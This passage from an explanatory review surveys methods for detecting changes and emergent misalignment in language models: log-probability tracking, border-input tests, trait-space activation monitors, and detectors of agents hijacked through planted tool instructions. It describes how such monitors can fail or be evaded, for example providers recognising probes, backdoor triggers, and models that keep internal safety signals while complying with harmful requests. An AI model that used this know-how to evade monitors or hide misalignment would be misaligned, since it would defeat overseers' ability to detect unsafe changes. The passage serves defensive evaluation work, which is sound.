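Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two versions, and *m* is the number of different tokens observed. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 before a change and −0.6, −1.4 and −2.8 after it, S is 0.13. A permutation test shows how often chance alone would produce a score that high.

To measure the method's sensitivity, they built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered versions of a model, ranging from barely changed to badly damaged. It fine-tunes some versions for 1 to 512 steps, on one real conversation between a user and GPT-4 per step. It alters the others by removing between 0.1% and all of the parameters, or by adding random noise to them. These doses are known, like Kaplan's, but they are amounts of change to the model rather than amounts of harmful data.

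The table compares log probability tracking with two alternatives on five open models of up to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | What it compares | AUROC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra test | Accuracy on 100 questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality test | Wording of 25 continuations | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

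The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probability tracking is its lower cost. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices and one reading an hour, so ten new readings take ten hours to collect.

An average AUROC can hide large differences between kinds of change. For example, a test would score 0.915 if it detected 83% of the altered versions perfectly and did no better than chance on the rest. On TinyChange, log probability tracking reached an AUROC of 0.9 when only a thousandth of the parameters were removed. The algebra test reached that score when a sixteenth were removed, and the model equality test when half were removed. Chauvin and colleagues also report that log probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning.

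All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the parameters about as far as one step of ordinary fine-tuning. However, TinyChange uses the same low learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each step) for both. People who use LoRA usually choose a much higher rate, so their changes would probably be easier to detect.

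Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected models whose parameters are public, where users might expect the most stability.

This monitor was much less sensitive than the laboratory version. To avoid alarms from small shifts and noisy endpoints, it compared each 24-hour period with the one before and raised an alarm only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. One step of fine-tuning would probably change the probabilities far less. The number of false alarms is unknown. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

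### Border inputs

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many AI providers, returned log probabilities on request. An evaluator testing the others has only their answers to work with. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only those answers. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have nearly identical probabilities.

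At a temperature of 0, a model normally begins its answer to a prompt with the same token every time. On a border input, two tokens are almost tied as the most likely first token, so tiny rounding differences decide which one the model outputs, and repeated requests produce a mixture of both. A small change in the model's parameters can break the tie, after which the model outputs the same one every time.

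To show why these prompts are so sensitive, the paper derives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). A model first gives each token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. A change in the parameters shifts the scores. In plain terms, the ratio is:

SNR² = (variance of the score shifts, weighted by token probability) / temperature²

If a change raises every score equally, the variance is zero and the model's answers stay the same. The formula includes the temperature because a lower temperature magnifies differences between scores.

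When two tokens are tied, each keeps a probability of one half however low the temperature falls. The variance stays constant while the temperature shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit. When one token leads, its probability approaches 1 as the temperature falls. The variance then shrinks much faster than the square of the temperature, so the ratio falls to zero.

The next table applies this to a change that shifts one token's score by 0.01 relative to another's. It gives the number of answers needed to detect the change with 80% power, using a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and assuming the evaluator already knows the baseline probabilities. In the last column, the leading token's score is 1 higher than the other's.

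| Temperature | Answers needed, two tokens tied | Answers needed, one token ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 310,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 14 million |
| 0.05 | 620 | 75 billion |

The result holds only if the change shifts the tied tokens' scores by different amounts. The paper shows that almost any random change to the parameters will do this, but someone who alters a model deliberately could try to preserve the tie.

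Limited precision and server noise make ties between two scores easy to find in practice, though in theory two scores are almost never exactly equal. The researchers sent very short prompts to 131 commercial endpoints, three times each at a temperature of 0, and kept those that produced more than one answer as border inputs. They found at least one border input on 102 of the endpoints.

Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) collects three answers to each of five border inputs and compares them with 50 stored answers to each. On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, it reached an AUROC of 0.9, and 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning. Testing every hour would cost about $2.20 a year. The best alternative that used only the answers, a version of the model equality test, reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88.

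In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. An operator who had tested only the old model for safety would need to know about the switch. The notice confirms the switch but is not evidence that the new model was less safe.

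### Detectable changes and dangerous changes

The smallest amount of fine-tuning in TinyChange is one training step on a chat with GPT-4. Most such steps are unlikely to matter for safety, but both sensitive methods can detect them.

Alarms can also go off when the model has not changed. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, collected 800 short answers at each reading and compared them with a baseline. In November 2025 they monitored several providers of the same model, Kimi K2. One provider's endpoint triggered an alarm at nearly every reading, while that of Moonshot, the model's developer, triggered none. In December, a third provider confirmed that an alarm had coincided with a move to different hardware after a machine failed.

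Changes in settings can have the same effect. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick repeatedly from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each option. With 250 requests, costing between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, the test usually detects that a reseller has substituted another model. But for some models, even minor changes in settings triggered an alarm. The test also cannot show whether the cause is a different model, an added search tool or some other change in the service.

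The scores in these tests, like the distance that Richter and colleagues measured, do not show whether a model has become safer or more dangerous. A larger score does not reliably indicate a more severe change either. Replacing a model with an equally safe one from another company would produce a very large score, while training that slightly weakens a model's refusals might produce a small one, because the letter "x" has nothing to do with refusing.

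Whether a sensitive test detects a dangerous change that affects only rare prompts depends on how the change was made. Fine-tuning usually alters parameters throughout the model, so if an attacker trained a model to misbehave only when it sees a secret phrase, the log probabilities after "x" would probably shift too. A sensitive test could detect that shift even though a safety test without the phrase would find nothing wrong. A sensitive test could also have flagged the models fine-tuned on harmful fish recipes, which looked aligned on standard questions.

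Other dangerous changes leave the response to "x" unchanged. A provider might switch off a filter that blocks answers about weapons, or send only long conversations to a cheaper model. Tests using log probabilities or border inputs would miss these changes, however sensitive the tests were. Testing a random sample of ordinary requests helps little if the change affects very few of them. If it affects one request in 10,000, a sample of 250 has only about a 2.5% chance of including an affected one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns against treating a passed equality test as proof that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the samples evaluated.

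Highly sensitive probes can also be easier to recognise, which lets a dishonest provider answer them with the original model. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026) found this for image classifiers in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*.

No one knows how often an alarm triggered by any change coincides with a loss of safety. TinyChange does not measure harm, and Chauvin's group did not report safety tests on the endpoints flagged in either of its two live trials.

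### Using a cheap alarm to trigger a behavioural test

Chauvin and colleagues suggest running log probability tracking often and investigating more thoroughly when it raises an alarm. They do not offer it as a safety test. This cheap test cannot measure harm, but under their scheme it only has to show when a behavioural test is worth running.

The scheme is most useful to customers and regulators, who may not know when a provider changes a model. It could also help developers discover unintended changes. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak.

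The number of false alarms at the end of the process is approximately:

(n × α₁ + c) × α₂

Here *n* is the number of cheap tests a year, α₁ is their false alarm rate, *c* is the number of real but harmless changes they flag, and α₂ is the false alarm rate of the behavioural test.

The table describes an operator who runs the cheap test daily on 100 endpoints. At the rate found in the log probability trial, these endpoints would change 86 times a year if every suspected change were real. The table assumes that two of these changes are harmful and that the cheap test catches all 86. It also assumes that the behavioural test has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, like the test with 400 prompts when compliance rises by 3.8 points.

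| False alarm rate of the cheap test | Behavioural tests per year | False alarms after both tests | Share of final alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,911 | 95 | 2% |
| 1% | 451 | 22 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 123 | 6 | 21% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 4 | 27% |
| No cheap test, weekly behavioural tests | 5,200 | 260 | Under 1% |

The scheme greatly reduces false alarms only if the cheap test's threshold is much stricter than the usual 5%. Tightening it below about 0.1% helps little more, because the 84 harmless changes still produce about four false alarms.

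Making the cheap test more sensitive can create more work for the operator, since it will flag more harmless changes. If it flagged ten of these per endpoint each year, the operator would have to run 1,000 behavioural tests and would get about 50 false alarms from them, even if every alarm from the cheap test reflected a real change. With readings every four hours, an endpoint that triggers an alarm each time, like the unstable one that Leshin and colleagues found, would need about 2,200 behavioural tests a year. For such an endpoint, the operator should include the provider's normal variation in the null runs and accept a less sensitive alarm.

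An operator who runs fewer behavioural tests can make each one larger. Weekly tests with 400 prompts use about 21,000 answers per endpoint each year. The operator could instead run a behavioural test only after an alarm from a cheap test that doesn't measure safety behaviour. If the cheap test has a 0.1% false alarm rate, an endpoint needs only about 1.2 behavioural tests a year. For roughly the same number of answers, the operator could then measure the baseline with 10,000 prompts and use another 10,000 after each alarm. The minimum detectable drift would fall from 3.8 points to about 0.8, making the behavioural test almost five times as sensitive.

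The operator also finds out sooner. In the earlier example of a model drifting towards a breach, 400 prompts were slightly too few, partly because up to a week could pass before the next test. If a daily alarm cuts the wait to one day, the test only has to detect a rise of 3.9 points instead of 3.5, and 400 prompts are enough. This assumes that the daily alarm can detect whatever is causing the drift.

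The drawback is that a harmful change has to trigger both tests. If the cheap test catches 90% of harmful changes and the behavioural test catches 80% of those, the scheme catches 72%. If the operator compares each day's readings with a fixed baseline, the cheap test has several chances to catch a lasting change. With a 30% chance of an alarm each day and independent readings, the chance of at least one alarm within a week is 92%. The live log probability monitor lacked this advantage because its baseline moved every day, so a sudden change could trigger it for only a day or so.

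Repeating the cheap test does not help with changes it cannot detect, such as a disabled filter, so the operator still needs to run some behavioural tests on a fixed schedule. Testing all 100 endpoints every three months would add 400 tests and about 20 false alarms a year. That is more than three times as many false alarms as the alarm-triggered tests produce with a 0.1% threshold. Setting the scheduled tests' false alarm rate at 1% would reduce their false alarms to four a year, but each test would then need about 650 prompts instead of 400 to keep the same power.

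## Do internal signals move before behaviour does?

The cheap tests described so far show that a model has changed, but not whether it has become more dangerous. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can also measure its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Some patterns in the activations are associated with traits such as honesty or harmlessness. If harmful training shifts those patterns before it makes the answers worse, monitoring them could give developers a warning in time to stop the training.

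### Measuring drift along a trait direction

At each layer of a language model, the activations for one token are a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers treat as a point in space. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) find directions in this space for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to be corrected), sycophancy and confidence.

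For each trait they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it. For harmlessness, one of the prompts describes a safe assistant and another describes an assistant that ignores safety. Each system prompt is followed by the same 30 questions, which gives 150 sets of activations with the trait and 150 without it. They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. The trait direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to a length of 1:

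d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

They do this once, using the model as it was before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning they save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 10 training steps. They give each checkpoint 115 neutral prompts on subjects such as software, ethics and loneliness, and average the activations. The drift along a trait is:

Δs = (h̄_now − h̄_start) · d

The dot product multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. If the activations had only two dimensions, the average moved by (2, 1) and the trait direction was (0.6, 0.8), the drift would be (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) = 2. Movement at right angles to the trait direction adds nothing to the drift.

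Directions taken from the original model can only work if the fine-tuned model still uses the same internal patterns. Kaplan cites work by Galichin and colleagues suggesting that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses features it already has.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced an earlier version of the same idea, persona vectors, in 2025. To find a direction for "evil", a researcher has the model write both evil and helpful answers to the same questions, then takes the difference between the average activations for the two sets.

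### How accurate is trait-space monitoring?

Nghiem and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2). They calibrated the monitor on four datasets: insecure code, harmful medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture in which some harmful requests were granted, and harmless mathematics. They then tested it on three others: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with negative associations. The test used three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset, giving 36 training runs of 13 checkpoints each, or 468 in total.

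To measure misalignment, they asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the answers. As in the method described earlier, a coherent answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on the calibration data to estimate the misalignment rate from the seven drifts. A checkpoint counts as dangerous if its measured rate is above 6%, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate is above 6%.

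They chose the 6% cut-off using only the calibration data. For each candidate cut-off, they trained the random forest on two seeds, tested it on the third, and calculated a score that gives precision more weight than the share of dangerous checkpoints caught. The 5% cut-off scored 93.6% and the 6% cut-off scored 93.4%. They chose 6% because the monitor missed 8.4% of dangerous checkpoints at that cut-off, compared with 16.0% at 5%.

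The table shows how the monitor and some alternatives did on the 468 test checkpoints.

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% (4 of 217) | 2.0% (5 of 251) | 0.989 |
| Drift along one combined axis | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

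A single direction, the combined axis, explains 78.6% of the variance in the drift. Movement along it mainly means less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. The axis is not enough alone, because two Llama runs had moved equally far along it when their misalignment rates were 4.0% and 29.2%. The choice of traits also matters, since the monitor missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions unrelated to safety, such as humour and formality.

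These results do not appear to depend heavily on the choice of judge. When Gemini 2.5 Flash re-scored the answers from the end of each run, all 36 runs fell on the same side of the cut-off as they had with GPT-4o.

The monitor's low error rates depend heavily on the calibration data. Both harmful test datasets contain bad advice, and so does the medical dataset used for calibration. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical data out of the calibration and tested on it instead, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. The low error rates therefore apply to bad advice on new subjects, after the monitor has been calibrated on bad-advice data for the same model.

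### Accurate classification is not early warning

Nghiem and colleagues define lead time as the training step at which the measured rate first crossed 6%, minus the step at which the predicted rate first did. Both rates crossed 6% in 24 of the 36 runs, with a mean lead time of 0.4 steps and a median of zero. Their error counts for each model and dataset show which runs had early or late alarms.

| Alarm compared with the crossing | Runs | Which runs |
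|---|---|---|
| 20 steps early | 1 | Qwen, financial advice |
| 10 steps early | 3 | Llama, financial advice |
| Same checkpoint | 16 | All others |
| 10 steps late | 4 | Gemma, misinformation (3); Qwen, financial advice (1) |

The monitor's five false alarms were all early alarms, and its four missed checkpoints were its four late alarms. Each of the three Llama runs had one false alarm, and the Qwen run had two. These alarms counted as false because the measured rate was still below the 6% cut-off, although each run crossed it one or two checkpoints later.

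The random forest learned to estimate the current misalignment rate. The more accurate its estimates, the more closely its alarms coincide with the crossing, and a monitor with no errors would have a lead time of zero. The random forest predicted later crossings poorly. Of the 251 safe checkpoints, 95 come from runs that did cross, and it flagged only five of these. The other 156 come from the 12 runs on number sequences, which never became dangerous.

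The estimate of 0.4 steps is also imprecise. Runs that differed only in their seed behaved alike, so the 24 runs are closer to eight independent cases. If we count them as eight, the 95% interval for the mean runs from about 4 steps late to 5 steps early. The checkpoints are also 10 steps apart, so an alarm recorded at the same checkpoint as the crossing could have come several steps before or after it.

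Noise in the behavioural test adds to the uncertainty. If all 72 answers can be scored, a checkpoint counts as dangerous when at least five are misaligned. A model whose true misalignment rate is 4% would reach that threshold in about 16% of tests, and a model whose true rate is 10% would fall short in about 14%. Some measured crossings probably came too early by chance, which would make the monitor look slower than it is.

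An operator who wants earlier alarms could set the alarm threshold below 6% while still defining danger as 6%, but this would cause false alarms on harmless training. In a later experiment, the monitor predicted misalignment rates of 4.25% for Mistral and 3.35% for Llama after harmless fine-tuning, although neither model gave a single misaligned answer. An alarm at 4% would have flagged the Mistral runs, and one at 3% would have flagged the Llama runs as well. A monitor trained to predict the rate 20 steps ahead might do better, but it would need calibration runs in which the activations do change that early.

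The main advantage of the trait-space monitor is that it needs less compute than a behavioural test. It only has to read 115 prompts, while a behavioural test has to generate 72 answers and send each to a judge twice. Nghiem and colleagues recommend using the monitor to decide when to run a behavioural test, like the low-compute alarm in the two-stage scheme described earlier. During training, an alarm that comes 10 steps late does little harm, because the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and no users have access to the model yet.

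### Harmless training also moves activations

A monitor that responds to any large movement would raise alarms throughout ordinary fine-tuning. To test for this, Nghiem and colleagues used a dataset of first-person stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious story for each prompt in the dataset. They fine-tuned each of the four models on both versions, so each model's runs differed only in the stories.

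Harmless stories moved the activations 72% as far as reckless stories did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. But the harmless runs ended with misalignment rates of at most 0.5%, compared with 7% to 26% for the reckless runs. The monitor mostly told the two kinds of run apart because it uses the pattern across all seven traits, not just the distance. It wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones.

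All six missed checkpoints had measured rates between 6.1% and 8.3%. A monitor would have to be most reliable in that range, just above the cut-off, to give a useful warning.

Longer training makes distance even less informative. Over 626 steps of training on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, the models' misalignment rates stayed below 6%, but a monitor that used only distance along the combined axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues fixed this by adding the number of training steps to the monitor's inputs and a long harmless run to its calibration data. The monitor then flagged none of the checkpoints for three models and 2.8% for Gemma.

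These controls cover few harmless datasets. The monitor raised no alarm in the 12 runs on number sequences, but even if those runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 22%.

### Signals from small harmful shares

Better evidence for early internal signals comes from models trained on different shares of bad data. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation down into a few features from a set of 2.1 million. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose in models with emergent misalignment, then amplified each of the top 1,000 in the original GPT-4o to see which made it misbehave.

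One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better, which suggests that the feature helps cause the misbehaviour. It was already active when 5% of the training answers were incorrect, well below the 25% to 75% at which their behavioural test first showed misalignment. They propose using such features as an early-warning system.

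However, the researchers picked the feature because it was more active in models they already knew to be misaligned, so its success in separating aligned from misaligned models may not hold for models they didn't analyse. To use it as an alarm, a developer would also need to know how active it becomes after many kinds of harmless training.

In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) claims an even larger gap for a detector built without examples of harmful behaviour. The method gives the same 10 to 30 prompts to the original and fine-tuned models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to remove the features that mostly reflect writing style. The size of what remains is the drift score.

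Parekh fine-tuned a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on medical advice in which 1% to 20% of the answers were harmful. The drift score separated these models from cleanly trained ones with an AUROC of 1.000 even when only 1% of the answers were harmful, and at every higher share tested. The models produced harmful text only when the share was 7.5% or more. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so the score does not respond to every change.

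Comparing 1% with 7.5% is unfair because the two detectors have different thresholds. The internal detector raises an alarm when the score is more than two standard deviations above the average for clean models, which allows false alarms in about 2.5% of cases. The output detector raises an alarm when more than 5% of answers to 30 prompts are harmful, which means at least two. The harmless models gave no harmful answers, so setting the threshold at one might have produced few false positives.

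Thirty prompts is also a very small test. Even if none of the 30 answers is harmful, the true rate could be as high as 9.5%. Output that seems clean at a dose of 5% may therefore include harmful answers that a larger test would find. A fair comparison would set both thresholds on the same clean models, at the same false alarm rate, and report the smallest dose that each detector catches 80% of the time.

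There are also reasons to doubt the perfect scores. The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.28 standard deviations at a dose of 1% and 3.67 at 20%. Parekh's formula for the detection limit relies on the gap growing in proportion to the dose, which would make it 20 times as large at the higher dose. Something other than the amount of harmful data may therefore explain much of the score. Also, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with a gap of 3.28 should catch about 90% of contaminated models at its threshold, not 100%.

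The AUROC is based on scores for individual prompts, so it may show only that two particular models differ. Measuring how much harmless fine-tuned models differ from one another requires many separately trained models, not more prompts. When Parekh repeated the test on other model families at a dose of 5%, three of the four models reached an AUROC of at least 0.95.

Wang et al. and Parekh compare finished models trained on different amounts of bad data, while Nghiem et al. follow each model through its training. A signal at a low dose of bad data does not mean that misbehaviour will follow. If training ends after a dose of 1%, the model's behaviour may never come near the breach level. The signal is a warning only if the model will be trained on more bad data, or if it misbehaves on prompts the evaluator has not tried.

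A weak behavioural test can also make an internal signal seem to move before behaviour does. In Kaplan's study, Qwen's activations shifted at doses where its answers looked unchanged with reasoning on but had clearly drifted with reasoning off. The activations therefore shifted before the test with reasoning on showed a change, but not necessarily before the test with reasoning off did.

### When behaviour changes and activations do not

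Internal signals can also fail to move at all. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a scanner that checks finished models for damaged safety training. It measures how far apart a model's activations are for harmful and harmless content. Safety training tends to separate these activations, so a small gap suggests that someone has removed or weakened the training.

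The scanner classified 10 of 14 model configurations correctly, or 71%. With so few models, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 42% to 92%. The size of the gap was only loosely related to how often a model complied with harmful requests, with a correlation of −0.55, so the gap explains about 30% of the variation between models. The rank correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance.

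The clearest failure was a version of DarkIdol, a model fine-tuned to answer without restrictions. It complied with 97% of harmful requests, yet its activations separated harmful from harmless content more clearly (5.45 standard deviations) than those of some models that had lost their safety training (0.5 to 1.4). The direction associated with refusing was also intact. The model apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but this no longer led it to refuse.

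The scanner cannot detect this kind of change at any threshold. An operator who ran behavioural tests only after an internal alarm would never have tested DarkIdol.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds that emergent misalignment depends heavily on small details of the training data, and finds only limited evidence for a stable internal signature. If the signature varies with these details, a monitor calibrated on a few datasets could miss the same misbehaviour in models trained on others.

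### How abrupt changes shorten the warning

The faster a model changes, the less time there is between a monitor's alarm and the breach. In the LoRA runs, drift along the combined axis built up over about 60 steps. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, the drift levelled off within 10 steps in all four models, and after that it no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed. Behaviour seems to have changed quickly as well, since 382 of the 468 checkpoints were above the 6% cut-off, compared with 217 in the LoRA runs.

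Suppose the misalignment rate climbs steadily from zero to 20%, a perfectly accurate monitor raises an alarm at 3%, and 6% counts as a breach. The table shows how much warning the developer gets if they check the model every 10 steps.

| Steps to reach 20% | Steps between 3% and 6% | Chance that a check falls between them |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 | 90% |
| 30 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15% |

With the fastest change, the first alarm would usually come after the breach, however accurate the monitor is. Checking at every step would give about one step of warning. Internal readings are most useful here because they take little compute, so a developer can run them far more often than a full behavioural test. But one step of warning helps only if the alarm pauses training automatically.

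Abrupt changes in behaviour are less of a problem when the activations change gradually. With reasoning on, the answers from Kaplan's Qwen showed no trend that would have predicted the jump in drift above a 75% dose, but the trait-space reading had been rising with the dose. An operator could use such a reading to estimate how close a model is to the jump, if earlier experiments on the same model had shown where the jump occurs.

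Some abruptness comes from how researchers measure behaviour. If a judge's alignment scores for all answers fall gradually from 60 to 20, the share of answers below 30 stays near zero for most of the decline and then rises sharply. The average score would show the change much earlier, without access to the activations. Details of the training data can have a similar effect. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once, but the speed was largely due to a difference in the length of the answers.

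Only whoever trains the model can use lead time measured in training steps. Customers receive each update complete, so a change that developed over 60 steps reaches them in a single update.

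## Do validated thresholds hold on new models, tasks and deployments?

Updating a model can invalidate the detector that monitors it. Each alarm threshold is set using one model, one set of prompts and one judge, and changing any of them can shift the detector's readings even if the behaviour that matters stays the same. Evaluators therefore have to validate a threshold before relying on it, and again whenever the model, prompts or judge change.

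### What validation has to show

A full validation has three steps:

1. Run the detector on fresh data from an unchanged model and count the false alarms.
2. Run it on harmful changes that played no part in building or tuning it, and count the misses.
3. Repeat both after any change to the model, the task or the judge.

The table shows how many independent cases an evaluator needs in order to claim, with 95% confidence, that the false alarm rate is at most 5% and the power is at least 80%.

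| Errors found | Unchanged cases needed | Changed cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 14 |
| 1 | 93 | 22 |
| 2 | 124 | 30 |

As in any ordinary test, the evaluator has to choose the number of cases in advance.

To test whether a detector catches harmful changes in general, each changed case should be a separately altered model. A thousand tests of one fine-tuned model show how reliably the detector catches that change, but little about how it would handle another. For example, Nghiem and colleagues' trait-space monitor failed in three models on medical advice that they had left out of its calibration data.

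The unchanged cases also have to resemble normal use, which is difficult when normal performance is declining, as in the long conversations described earlier.

### Choosing and testing a threshold on the same data

A detector will look better than it is if test data influenced its design, a problem known as leakage. Suppose an evaluator runs an unchanged model 19 times and sets the threshold just above the highest reading. Those runs produce no false alarms, but by the conformal rule the false alarm rate on new runs averages 5%.

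Choosing the best of several detectors can mislead even more. Suppose an evaluator tests ten detectors that are no better than chance (a true AUROC of 0.5) on 20 changed and 20 unchanged cases. With so few cases, the standard error of each measured AUROC is about 0.09. If the detectors' errors are independent, the best of the ten will have a measured AUROC of about 0.64 on average, and the best of 50 about 0.71. On new cases, the selected detector would average 0.5.

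Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a monitor at the retailer Target that uses language models to judge product recommendations. For each judge, they picked the threshold that worked best on about 420 labelled pairs of products, then reported its results on the same pairs. They acknowledge that these results do not show how well the thresholds would work on new data. They also tuned each threshold on two kinds of recommendation and tested it on a third.

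Splitting data at random into training and test sets does not always prevent leakage, because cases in both sets may share a detail that gives away the answer. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* cites MCPShield, a study of attacks on AI agents. In that study, detectors that relied on details such as tool names had an AUROC of 0.898 when the same tasks could appear in both training and test data, but 0.640 when they could not, because the detectors had partly learned to recognise the tasks.

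### Carrying a threshold into a new domain

The hijacked-agent study, published in October 2026, also tested thresholds in unfamiliar settings. AI agents call tools such as mail clients and payment services, and attackers can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the material a tool returns. The study's detectors use the record of a finished session to classify whether the agent was hijacked.

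The researchers trained their detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic sessions from five domains that share no tools (email, banking, web, coding and medicine). They trained on four domains and tested on the fifth, repeating this for each domain. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 80% of the hijacked sessions in its training data.

| What the detector reads | False alarm rate, familiar domains | False alarm rate, held-out domains |
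|---|---|---|
| How often each tool appears, plus general behaviour | 12% to 32% | 50% to 72% |
| The order of the tools, plus general behaviour | At most 7% | 44% to 76% in three domains |
| The meaning of each step, as embeddings | 0.1% | 5% to 11% in three domains |

A simpler detector that ignored tool names kept a usable threshold in four of the five domains, but it raised false alarms in 28% of harmless sessions even in familiar domains.

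Much of the increase came from inputs that the detectors had never seen in training. The detector that counts tools estimates the odds of an attack by adding up weighted evidence. In a held-out domain every tool is new, so all the detector's counts are zero. These zero counts multiplied the estimated odds by 5 to 7 for every session, harmless or not, but the threshold did not change.

Developers can prepare a detector for unfamiliar tools. The researchers retrained the detector that uses the order of the tools, replacing a fifth of the tool names with "unknown". They then hid more and more names in the test sessions. The retrained detector's false alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%, while the original's rose from 4.5% to 74%.

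Unfamiliar tools explain only part of the failure. The detector that uses embeddings can represent a new tool name as easily as an old one, but its threshold still failed. In banking and email, it caught only 35% and 62% of hijacked sessions, compared with 80% in familiar domains. Checking only for false alarms would not have revealed this drop.

### Recalibrating without labels

The researchers tried to correct the thresholds without finding out which sessions were attacks. They took 200 sessions from the new domain and moved the threshold until the detector raised alarms as often as it had in familiar domains. This reduced the average false alarm rate to between 22% and 31% for the detector that counts tools. But the detector that reads the order of the tools then caught only 12% to 27% of hijacked sessions, assuming 2% of sessions were attacks.

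Matching the alarm rate controls how many sessions a detector flags, but not which ones. If the detector ranks sessions poorly in the new domain, most of the sessions it flags will be harmless. The method is even less suitable for detecting drift, because when a model begins to misbehave more often, the alarm rate rises and recalibration raises the threshold until the extra alarms disappear.

A few labelled sessions are enough to detect a large rise in the false alarm rate. Suppose someone checks ten sessions from the new domain and confirms that they are harmless. If the false alarm rate is still 7%, the chance that three or more of them trigger an alarm is only about 3%. If the rate has risen to 44%, the chance is about 89%. Checking whether the detector still catches attacks requires examples of attacks from that domain, which are harder to obtain.

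Changing the threshold can't fix a detector that has learned the wrong signal. Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on recorded sessions from another benchmark, AgentDojo, where all their AUROCs fell between 0.47 and 0.52. The detector that counts tools flagged 22% of both harmless and hijacked sessions. Another detector, which read the full text, had reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift by relying on artifacts of how the data was generated, such as the term "2026", which appeared in 74% of harmless training sessions but only 5% of hijacked ones.

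AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that the researchers did not train on either benchmark, did much better. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request, and it reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. But its false alarm rate depended on both the judge model and the benchmark. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, it flagged 17% of harmless sessions in AgentDojo and 22% in AgentDrift. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 4% and 31%. An operator who chose the judge with fewer false alarms on one benchmark would therefore have had more false alarms on the other.

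These tests are severe, since few real deployments would replace every tool at once, and AgentDrift is synthetic. But performance declined gradually, and the tool-based detectors had lost their advantage over the simpler one by the time about half the tools were unfamiliar.

### A warning threshold that almost never went off

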